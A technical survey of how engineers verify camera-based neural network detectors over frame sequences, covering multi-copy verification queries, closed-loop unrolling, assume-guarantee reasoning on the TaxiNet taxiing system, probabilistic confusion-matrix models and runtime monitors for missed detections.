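When the input is a distance, T is a pair of inequalities, but for camera images even the set X is hard to define. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, give the example of "all images with a car that is 5 meters ahead". Such an image also depends on the car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road. Cordeiro and colleagues note that there is usually no precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will receive in operation. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, remarks that if we could define when a picture shows a dog, we would probably not need a neural network.

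T is harder still to define, because it has to describe pairs of images that show the same car in the same light, a tenth of a second apart. A limit on how much each pixel may change between frames cannot do this. When a black car moves in front of a white wall, pixels at its edge go from white to black in one frame. A limit that permits this change for every pixel lets any image follow any other, which reduces the requirement to the per-frame one. A tighter limit excludes ordinary motion, so the proof would omit sequences that occur on every drive. Either limit also permits an image to repeat unchanged.

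### Small changes to a recorded drive

Starting from a recorded sequence avoids the need to define T, because its frames did follow one another. Verification then only has to cover small changes to each frame, such as sensor noise. If the noise in one frame does not restrict the noise in the others, single-input queries are enough.

An engineer runs one query per frame and treats every frame without a proof as a possible miss. The longest run of such frames is an upper limit on the longest run of misses the noise can cause. If the tool proves detection in every frame of a 20-frame recording except frames 9 to 12, no permitted noise can cause more than four misses in a row. This is consistent with the recombination argument because the engineer counts the frames outside the queries.

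The limit may be pessimistic, since it assumes the worst noise in each frame. Varghese, Wicker and Lomuscio (2026), in *Hybrid Robustness Verification for Spatio-Temporal Neural Networks*, criticize the usual noise limits for video for assuming an attacker who can alter every frame. More seriously, the result covers only images very close to the recorded ones. It does not cover the same road with a darker car, which is the sort of difference that makes a detector miss a car for seconds at a time.

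### Several copies of the network in one query

Verification tools can handle T directly if the query contains k copies of the detector, one for each frame, and links their inputs. Until recently, the standard query language did not allow this, because VNN-LIB 1.0 assumed one network with one input and one output. Engineers worked around the restriction by merging the copies into a single larger network before verification, but then the file they verified was not the one they deployed.

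Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced a version that supports several networks in one query. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, set out its grammar, in which "equal-to" declares that two networks are copies of the same model. Apart from the opening line with the version number, the query for the one-number detector could read:

```
(declare-network f
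  (declare-input X1 float32 [1])
  (declare-output S1 float32 [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input X2 float32 [1])
  (declare-output S2 float32 [1]))
(assert (and (>= X1[0] 10.0) (<= X1[0] 60.0)))
(assert (and (>= X2[0] 10.0) (<= X2[0] 60.0)))
(assert (>= (- X1[0] X2[0]) 1.0))
(assert (<= (- X1[0] X2[0]) 1.11))
(assert (and (< S1[0] 0.5) (< S2[0] 0.5)))
```

The last line describes two misses, and the two lines before it describe T. The query searches for a counterexample, so if no values satisfy all the assertions, the detector cannot miss twice in a row. A ban on 14 consecutive misses needs 14 declarations. For a limit of one miss in five frames, the final assertion would list the same ten pairs of misses as the temporal formula.

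Bollig defines a logic that can apply a network to several inputs and relate them by linear arithmetic. For ReLU networks, an algorithm can in theory always answer a query in this logic, because every ReLU network translates into formulas of linear arithmetic, which is decidable.

Verifying 14 copies of a network together can also take far more computation than verifying one. Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so a network with N of them has up to 2ᴺ combinations to check, and 14 copies have up to 2¹⁴ᴺ. Memory already limits the verification of a single copy. In Vorobyov and Ilyushin's example, one layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units needs about 4 GB for its weights alone. Those inputs could hold a greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels, whereas Daedalean's aircraft detector receives images of 512 by 512. Copies can share their weights, but Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that in the most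 thorough mode of verification, most of the memory goes to parameters that the tool keeps for each unit. The number of these parameters would presumably grow with the number of copies.

Roy and colleagues expect the "equal-to" declaration to make verification much faster, because a tool can reuse deductions about one copy for the others. However, the tool must still account for how the copies' inputs are related. If a method calculates the range of each copy's output separately, and either copy can miss, its result will allow both to miss at once. The method loses the tolerance because it ignores the link between the inputs, just as the range method above ignored the link between y₁ and y₂.

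A particular tool may also be unable to process a valid query. The new standard defines subsets of the language that different tools may support, and when Daggitt announced it, the existing tools still had to be upgraded. For real camera images, the query still needs assertions that describe T. The language now allows these assertions, but nobody knows how to write them in terms of pixels.

### Networks that take a whole clip

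A single-input query does cover a sequence when the network takes several frames as one input and returns one answer for the clip. *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (2019) studies such a network, which recognises human actions. A large image network, VGG16, processes each frame, and a recurrent network combines the results. The paper measures robustness as the smallest change in optical flow (the apparent motion between neighbouring frames) that alters the label, and computes lower and upper bounds on this value. The reported bounds, 52.95 and 5,670.31, differ by a factor of more than 100, so the size of change the network withstands remains very uncertain.

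Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, describe a tool that covers changes to the pixels themselves. It represents a set of clips as

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, where the α values satisfy a list of linear inequalities.

Here c is the original clip, and each v is a clip-sized pattern of change. The tool calculates how each layer of the network transforms the whole set. This representation is called VolumeStar and belongs to the same line of work as *Robustness Verification of Video Classification Neural Networks*.

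In principle, the inequalities could express some of what T requires. One pattern could brighten all the frames together, or an inequality could keep the brightness of neighbouring frames similar. The published test instead applied the same noise limit to every frame, on a network that classified four-frame clips of handwritten digits. With each pixel allowed to change by up to 1, 2 or 3 steps out of 255, the tool verified seven of ten clips, in an average of 35 to 38 seconds per clip. It reached no result for the other three because its calculated ranges were too wide. More frames or larger images increase the memory and time needed.

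Even a complete proof of this kind would not limit how many frames in a row a detector can miss a pedestrian. Suppose a tool proves that no permitted noise changes a network's label of "pedestrian crossing" for a 16-frame clip. The network may have based that label on a single clear frame. A detector that processes the same frames one by one could miss the pedestrian in the other 15, and the proof does not apply to that detector.

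The label would limit runs of misses if the engineer built the clip network from k copies of the detector and a unit that takes their highest score. "Detected somewhere in the clip" would then mean that at least one of the k frames is not a miss. But this is the same query with k copies, except that the copies are inside one network.

A video network on a moving vehicle also has to produce labels repeatedly, for example by labelling a clip of the last four frames each time a new frame arrives. Neighbouring clips then share three of their four frames, and the network can mislabel several clips in a row. The vehicle therefore needs a limit on runs of wrong labels, which cannot be expressed as a query about one clip either.

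For a larger network, Tumlin and colleagues give up complete coverage. Their tool tested three properties of TinyYOLO, a single-image object detector, in about two minutes each. It uses 9,230 samples to calculate a set of outputs. With at least 99.9% confidence, a new input from the same distribution has at least a 99.9% probability of producing an output in that set. All three properties held in this sense. The guarantee leaves up to one input in a thousand uncovered and, like any per-frame rate, does not limit how many uncovered inputs occur in a row.

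### Networks with memory

A recurrent network carries information from frame to frame. At frame t, it combines the new image xₜ with its previous internal state hₜ₋₁:

hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, xₜ).

Such a state can turn a sequence requirement into a condition on single steps. For example, the detector can keep a counter c that increases by one after each miss and returns to zero after each hit. A ban on 14 consecutive misses is then the condition c < 14 at every step. The recombination argument no longer applies, because c depends on the earlier frames as well as the current one.

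Proving the condition with a tool raises the same difficulty. If the tool treats c and x as one input and allows any c from 0 to 13 with any image, it must include the case where c is 13 and the image is missed, which makes the next count 14. The proof then succeeds only if no image is ever missed. To prove the condition when some images are missed, the tool needs information about which images can arrive after 13 misses, and that again depends on T.

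When sequences can be of unlimited length, no algorithm can determine for every recurrent network whether it accepts any input sequence at all. Bollig's notes cover this result, known as the undecidability of the emptiness problem. If the number of steps is fixed, engineers can write out the network once per step to get an ordinary network without memory. Bollig's result for ReLU networks then applies to this network, which is several times as large as the original.

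Of the 16 tools that Tumlin and colleagues compare, three support recurrent networks and only NNV3 supports video. NNV3 can also vary the number of time steps within a fixed range. However, the detectors discussed so far have no memory. They rely on conventional trackers, which a proof about a recurrent network does not cover.

### Unrolling the closed loop

The vehicle's own motion can determine which image comes next. In the one-number example, a vehicle that stays 27.5 metres behind the car ahead misses it in every frame. But a vehicle that relies on this detector would speed up after losing the car. If it accelerates at 3.02 m/s², as in the stopped-car case, it reaches 27 metres after 0.58 seconds and detects the car again. By then it is approaching at 1.7 m/s, and emergency braking removes that speed within about half a metre if the car ahead keeps a constant speed. The misses therefore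 do not continue indefinitely, but a proof of this must take the vehicle's dynamics into account.

Research on this kind of proof has its own benchmarks. In a report on the ARCH-COMP competition, Sasaki (2026) separates closed-loop behaviour from specifications of a network on its own. The usual form of the loop is

next state = D(state, C(P(state, surroundings))),

where P is the camera, C is the network that turns the image into a command, and D describes the vehicle's motion. A tool can calculate with C and D. It cannot do so with a real camera, so it needs a model of P.

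Cai and colleagues train a generative network to produce the camera image for a given vehicle state. A few extra inputs represent the surroundings and vary the image. They connect this generator to the controller and the equations of motion to form one network whose input and output are both vehicle states. Unrolling joins several copies of this combined network end to end, so that one query covers several frames.

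One of their two case studies is an emergency brake for a stopped car, which works in steps of 0.05 seconds:

dₖ₊₁ = dₖ − 0.05vₖ and vₖ₊₁ = vₖ − 0.05aₖ,

where d is the distance to the car, v the speed and a the braking that the controller chooses from the image. These equations do the work of T, since they determine the distance that the next image has to show. Cai and colleagues divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells. For each cell, they tried to prove that the vehicle stops before it reaches the car.

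| Controller | Cells in which simulations found collisions | Proved safe, 1 step per query | Proved safe, 2 steps | Proved safe, 3 steps | Undecided after 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| With transformer layers | 3,517 | 390 | 2,890 | 5,707 | 776 |

The zero in the table comes from rounding. After each query, the method replaces the set of possible states with all the cells that the set touches, so longer queries mean less frequent rounding. A vehicle in the farthest cell with a speed below 0.3 m/s moves at most 1.5 centimetres in one step, but that may be enough to touch the next cell, which is 60 centimetres wide. The next query must then include every position in that cell. After 99 steps, or five seconds, the method can no longer exclude a collision, although the real vehicle would need more than three minutes to cover the distance.

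Running the convolutional controller less often similarly makes it easier to verify. At ten steps a second instead of 20, the undecided share falls from 38.7% to 7.4%, and at five it falls to 3.5%. The controller was also a little less safe at these lower rates, with slightly more collisions in simulation.

The networks were small by the standards of driving. The convolutional version had eight convolutional layers across the image generator and controller, and the other version had 22, plus two self-attention layers. Queries longer than three steps were impractical. At 20 steps a second, three steps cover 0.15 seconds, less than a third of the 0.48-second tolerance time in the stopped-car case. However, the method chains queries together to cover longer periods.

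These proofs apply to images the generator produces, and Cai and colleagues state that safety on those images does not guarantee safety on the road. In the braking study, each of the four inputs that vary the picture could change by only 0.01 in either direction. A generator trained on ordinary images may also never produce the unusual car that a real detector persistently misses, and the proof would then omit the most dangerous sequences.

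*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) requires only that the controller respond to the camera model's generated image as it would to the real one. The images need not match pixel by pixel, which makes the model easier to learn, but someone still has to show that the responses agree in every state that matters. The formulation also assigns one image to each state, so covering two cars of different colours at the same distance requires a larger state description or a separate proof.

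Other researchers calculate the image from geometry instead of learning it, as in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025). A runway has known markings and dimensions, so the aircraft's position largely determines where the runway's edges appear in the image. Cai and colleagues consider geometric camera models accurate but unsuitable for complex scenes. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) reports that work on closed loops with cameras has dealt mainly with runway landing and lane tracking, and that few studies handle camera images directly.

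A proof of the unrolled loop is stronger than a limit on misses in one respect, because it shows that the vehicle stops in time whatever errors the network makes. But it gives the developers of a detector no requirement to test against, and the emergency brake in Cai and colleagues' study does not produce a list of detections. If the developers retrain the network, they have to repeat the proof for the entire loop.

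## Proving the system safe under an assumption about the sequence

Developers can avoid repeating the whole proof after each retraining by splitting it into two premises, an approach called assume-guarantee reasoning:

1. The controller and the vehicle are safe for every sequence of perception outputs that satisfies an assumption A.
2. The camera and the network produce only sequences that satisfy A.

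Together, the premises imply that the complete system is safe. A new network affects only the second premise, and A gives the network's developers a requirement to work towards.

The difficulty is choosing A. If A is "the network never makes an error", the first premise is easy to prove but the second is false. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) compute the weakest A, which a network satisfies if and only if the system containing it is safe. The limit of 13 misses in the stopped-car case is also an assumption of this kind, but it is not the weakest because it rules out two harmless groups of nine misses.

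### A cart on a narrow ramp

The method works on finite models, which have a limited number of states connected by labelled steps. Suppose a cart follows a line along the middle of a narrow ramp. At each step, perception supplies one estimate of the cart's position, which is either good or bad.

| Position | After a good estimate | After a bad estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | Middle | Edge |
| Edge | Middle | Tipping |

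A tipping cart falls before the next estimate arrives, so the model has a fourth state, Fallen. The safety property is that the cart never falls. The tool computes the assumption in five steps:

1. **Compose with the negated property.** The tool adds an error state, which the model enters when the property fails. Fallen becomes this error state.
2. **Propagate errors backwards.** No estimate can save a tipping cart, so Tipping becomes an error too. Edge does not, because a good estimate still brings the cart back.
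3. **Determinise.** The tool merges all the states that one sequence of estimates can lead to. If any of them is an error, the merged state is an error. Here each sequence leads to a single state, so nothing changes.
4. **Complete.** If a state has no step for some estimate, the tool adds one that leads to a "sink" state, where every later estimate is allowed. The model never reads that estimate in that state, so there is no reason to forbid it. Middle and Edge already have steps for both estimates.
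5. **Remove the error state.** The step that led to it, a bad estimate at the edge, disappears as well.

Two states remain, Middle and Edge. A bad estimate leads from Middle to Edge, and only a good one leads out of Edge. The assumption is therefore that there are never two bad estimates in a row.

The third step matters if the cart's movement is unpredictable. Suppose a gust of wind can push the cart from Middle straight to Tipping after one bad estimate. That estimate can then lead to either Edge or an error, so the tool treats it as an error, and the assumption forbids bad estimates altogether.

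### An aircraft on a taxiway

Păsăreanu and colleagues applied the method to an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from each camera image. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and point no more than 35 degrees away from it.

The simplest model divides the position into left, centre and right, with boundaries 2.7 metres from the line, and the heading into left, straight and right, with boundaries at about 11.7 degrees. The controller turns the nine possible estimates into three commands: go straight, turn left or turn right. The researchers first confirmed that the model is safe when every estimate is correct. They then allowed any estimate, right or wrong, and computed the assumption, dividing the position into up to 101 intervals.

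| Position intervals | States of controller and aircraft | States of the assumption | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 5 | 261 | 13 | 0.13 s |
| 31 | 8,919 | 91 | 0.40 s |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 82 s |

The assumption stays small because it has one state for each combination of position and heading that the aircraft can reach. With three intervals each for position and heading, there are nine combinations, but the modelled aircraft is never on the left pointing right or on the right pointing left.

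The researchers also extracted local specifications from a version of the assumption that includes the true position. These specifications list the acceptable estimates for each combination.

| True position and heading | Commands that cause an error | Acceptable estimates out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | None | 9 |
| Centre, pointing left | Left | 6 |
| Centre, pointing right | Right | 6 |
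| Left, straight | Left | 6 |
| Right, straight | Right | 6 |
| Left, pointing left | Left, straight | 3 |
| Right, pointing right | Right, straight | 3 |

For example, if the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, the network may output that it is on the right and pointing straight. This is wrong, but the controller still turns left, as it should. Boeing uses these specifications to help work out requirements for the network.

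Each local specification applies to a single image, so developers can test it without recorded sequences. This is consistent with the finding that no per-frame condition can express a ban on consecutive errors, because that argument held the images fixed. Here, an error moves the aircraft and so changes the next image, and the aircraft's position reflects the effect of earlier errors. The specifications allow the network any error when the aircraft is on the centre line, but far fewer when it is near the edge.

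The assumption is only as reliable as the model of the aircraft's movement. If TaxiNet froze and reported "centre, straight" in every frame, it would satisfy the assumption, because the modelled aircraft would roll along the line forever. But a real aircraft pointing 10 degrees to one side also counts as "straight", and if it started on the centre line, it would leave the taxiway after 46 metres.

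### Monitoring the assumption instead of proving it

The researchers consider the second premise infeasible to prove because the network is too complex and nobody has a precise mathematical model of the camera and its surroundings. The lack of such a model also limits single-input queries on images.

For this network, the premise would probably be false anyway. If errors in position and heading are independent, the published model's error probabilities, measured on test images, imply that 26% of estimates are unacceptable when the aircraft is on the right and pointing right.

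Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore use the assumption as a monitor. The monitor follows the automaton as the estimates arrive, and aborts when the automaton permits no step for an estimate. A model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a model, confirmed that with this monitor in place the modelled aircraft never violates either safety property.

The drawback is that the monitor would abort often, after about 15 estimates on average with the published error probabilities. The probability of at least one abort approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, although it rises much more slowly for the more accurate of two networks.

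This monitor cannot access the aircraft's true position, which is why the system has a network to estimate it. An assumption that uses only estimates can never be more permissive than one that also uses true positions, and it may permit nothing.

In the taxiing model, the monitor can calculate the aircraft's true position from the commands, because the aircraft starts from a known position and each command moves it in exactly one way. If wind or a slippery surface could also shift the aircraft, as they can in reality, several positions would soon be possible. Only a right turn is safe when the aircraft is on the left and pointing left, and only a left turn is safe when it is on the right and pointing right. If the monitor could rule out neither case, it would have to reject every estimate. Another sensor that measured the position would solve this, provided it did not fail together with the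 camera.

### Replacing the network with a table of probabilities

If a network cannot satisfy the assumption, engineers can calculate how often the system fails. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replace the camera and TaxiNet with confusion matrices from 11,108 test images. For heading, the matrix gives these probabilities:

| True heading | Images | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
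|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

They combined this table and a similar one for position with the controller and the aircraft's movement to form a Markov chain. The model checker PRISM then calculated the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway within a given number of steps. For 30 steps, the calculation took less than a tenth of a second.

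The researchers also tested a guard that checks the network's internal activity for patterns associated with errors. About 82% of images pass. If one fails, the system reads the camera again, and it aborts after ten failures in a row. The guard made the modelled aircraft safer, and the calculated probability of aborting was very small.

That last result depends on independence. At each step, the model draws a new estimate using only the current position and heading, and does the same for the outcome of the guard's check. The probability of ten failed checks in a row is then 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸. But a camera dazzled by low sun will probably still be dazzled at the next reading. If each failure led to another with probability 0.9, the figure would be

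0.179 × 0.9⁹ = 7%.

The researchers assume that their test images are independent samples from a fixed distribution. This assumption is about how the data were collected, and it does not imply that successive images on one journey are independent.

### Multiplying along the path

Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, use the same approach to calculate the probability that a car satisfies a temporal formula. The independence assumption is visible in their equation for the probability of a path:

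P(s₀, s₁, …, sₙ) = P(s₀, s₁) × P(s₁, s₂) × … × P(sₙ₋₁, sₙ).

Each factor comes from the confusion matrix and ignores earlier errors.

In their example, a car must stop beside a pedestrian on the sidewalk. It starts at speed 10 and can lose one unit of speed per step. The classifier reports "pedestrian" with probability 10/15, "other object" with probability 2/15 and "empty" with probability 3/15. Either of the first two labels slows the car, so it needs nine of them, followed by "pedestrian" in the tenth step:

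(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 = 0.089.

Badithela and colleagues give the result as 0.895, which is ten times too high. The car actually stops in about 9% of cases.

If the errors are completely dependent, the classifier gives the pedestrian the same label in every step, and the car stops with probability 10/15, or 67%. Dependence helps this car because it needs ten favourable labels in a row. In the stopped-car case, a single detection can end a dangerous run of misses, so dependence makes the vehicle less safe. Assuming independence can therefore make a system look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

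### Intervals instead of single probabilities

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) relaxes some of these assumptions by building a separate probability table for each environmental condition. This accounts for errors that persist because of rain or darkness, but not for a car that the detector keeps missing in good weather.

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, replace each probability with an interval. They divide the distance to an obstacle into bins and calculate a confidence interval for the detection probability in each. With 42 bins, each interval needs 99.9% confidence for all of them to be right at once with 95% confidence. They then use a logistic regression to estimate how much the detection probability changes within a bin, and widen the intervals to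 allow for this. PRISM uses these intervals to calculate lower and upper bounds on the probability that the car stops in time.

They tested the method on an emergency brake in the driving simulator CARLA. To build the model, they collected 181,000 images from 500 approaches to a parked car. In another 500 runs, with the brake active and a starting speed of 20 m/s, the car crashed 330 times. The calculated bounds contained the observed rate at every bin width, while those from a model without confidence intervals never did.

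This is good evidence that the intervals are useful, but the model does not represent dependence between frames, because detection in each frame depends only on the current distance and fresh noise. The confidence intervals also treat the images as independent, although each approach supplied about 360 of them and all showed the same red Toyota.

An interval could cover dependence between frames if it included the probability of detection after a miss. For the persistent detector in the earlier example, this is 0.1, compared with 0.993 after a hit. But PRISM would then have to allow for the value 0.1 in every frame, so it would calculate the probability of 14 misses in a row as 0.9¹⁴, or 23%, when the actual probability is 1.7%.

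A better solution is to include in the Markov chain's state whether the previous frame was a miss, or whether the object is currently detectable. PRISM can analyse such a chain, but the extra probabilities have to come from labelled sequences.

### Noticing a miss without ground truth

A monitor for the assumption "never 14 misses in a row" has to recognise a miss. Logic-based monitors have little information to check when a detection is absent, so other monitors use the image, the driving conditions or the network's internal activity.

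**c-flow** looks for missing pedestrians in the image. Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues (2024), in *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection*, extrapolate a lost pedestrian's box from earlier detections and measure the optical flow inside it. They fit a straight line to the flow over recent frames and calculate

c-flow = sigmoid(Δd ÷ ε),

where Δd is the change in the length of the box's diagonal since the previous frame, and ε is the flow's total deviation from the line. A score near 0 suggests a miss. As written, a large ε pushes the score towards 0.5 instead of 0, so the result must depend heavily on how they normalise the two quantities, which they don't specify.

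In tests on 142 pedestrian tracks, c-flow with a threshold of 0.1 flagged 88% of misses when a collision was less than two seconds away, and at most 1% of correct detections. These tests used labelled boxes for the missed pedestrians. With extrapolated boxes, c-flow identified about 97% of the misses it had identified with labelled boxes.

The low rate of false alarms offers limited reassurance because the experiment compared missed pedestrians with detected ones, for whom no alarm is necessary. When a detection disappears on the road, the monitor has to distinguish a missed pedestrian from one who has left.

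The method also needs at least two detections in the previous five frames. It can therefore assess only the first four misses in an unbroken run, unless it replaces the missing detections with extrapolated boxes, as Lyssenko and colleagues suggest. It cannot find a pedestrian whom the detector has always missed.

**The fuzzy monitor** of Salvi and colleagues predicts misses from the weather, the type of road, the time of day and the image quality. It sorts conditions into groups and learns a readable rule for each. Two of the ten groups it found were unreliable, one of them being clear nights on city streets. Such a monitor could in principle warn of misses that persist as long as the conditions do.

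The monitor caught none of the roughly 11 hazardous misses of a car ahead in about 2,300 test images, and its safety gain was zero. This result does not support the abstract's claim that the monitor increased safety more than existing ones while keeping the system available. The monitor raised false alarms in only 3.2% of images. A neural network trained for the same task caught most of the hazardous misses but raised false alarms in 77% of images.

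***TRIM*** (October 2026) monitors a detector using its internal activity over several frames. The test set had 6,019 lidar frames, and in 918 of them the detector had missed at least one road user in a corridor ahead of the vehicle. At 95% recall, the strongest version of *TRIM* had a false-alarm rate of 0.759, compared with 0.818 for a monitor that used one frame at a time.

| Share of frames with a miss that trigger an alarm | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are correct |
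|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.239 | 27% |
| 80% | 0.502 | 22% |
| 90% | 0.642 | 20% |
| 95% | 0.759 | 18% |

Because 15% of all frames contained a miss, an alarm at 95% recall provides little information. The paper describes the monitor as a supplementary signal, not as a safety mechanism in its own right.

They found that a version that predicted misses half a second ahead did about as well as the same version applied to the current frame. One explanation is that many misses last at least half a second, which would make misses in nearby frames dependent.

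### From an alarm to a safe state

A monitor can contribute to a safety argument through the product

P(dangerous run without an alarm) = P(dangerous run) × P(no timely alarm, given such a run).

The persistent detector produced a run of at least 14 misses in 8.6% of encounters. A monitor that warned of 95% of those runs in time would leave 0.43% of encounters unprotected.

In the stopped-car case, the monitor needs to recognise only one of the first 13 misses, provided its alarm restores braking as quickly as a detection does. A monitor with 50% recall would have a 94% chance of raising an alarm within four missed frames if its errors were independent. Without independence, even a monitor that flags 95% of missed frames might raise no alarm during the longest runs of misses.

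Evaluators therefore have to measure alarms per run. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 95% of dangerous runs, they need it to catch all of 59 independent dangerous runs. None of the three monitors has been tested this way. *TRIM*'s labelled frames are half a second apart, and the fuzzy monitor's test used separate images.

The alarm must also trigger a response that is safe without the missing detection. c-flow indicates where the pedestrian should be, so the tracker could keep predicting the pedestrian's position for longer, or the planner could avoid that area. *TRIM* does not identify the missed object, which leaves only general responses such as slowing down. At 95% recall, it would trigger such a response in 79% of frames.

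Re-reading the camera helps if the error was isolated, but if the error persists, the extra readings use up the tolerance time. The vehicle then needs either enough room to stop or a source of information that does not depend on the failed detector, such as the raw obstacle points in Autoware.

In the taxiing model, an abort ends the run, and the aircraft counts as safe. A real aircraft seven metres from the centre line and pointing 30 degrees outwards would leave the taxiway after travelling another two metres, so the monitor would have to abort earlier, and the assumption would have to include the stopping distance.
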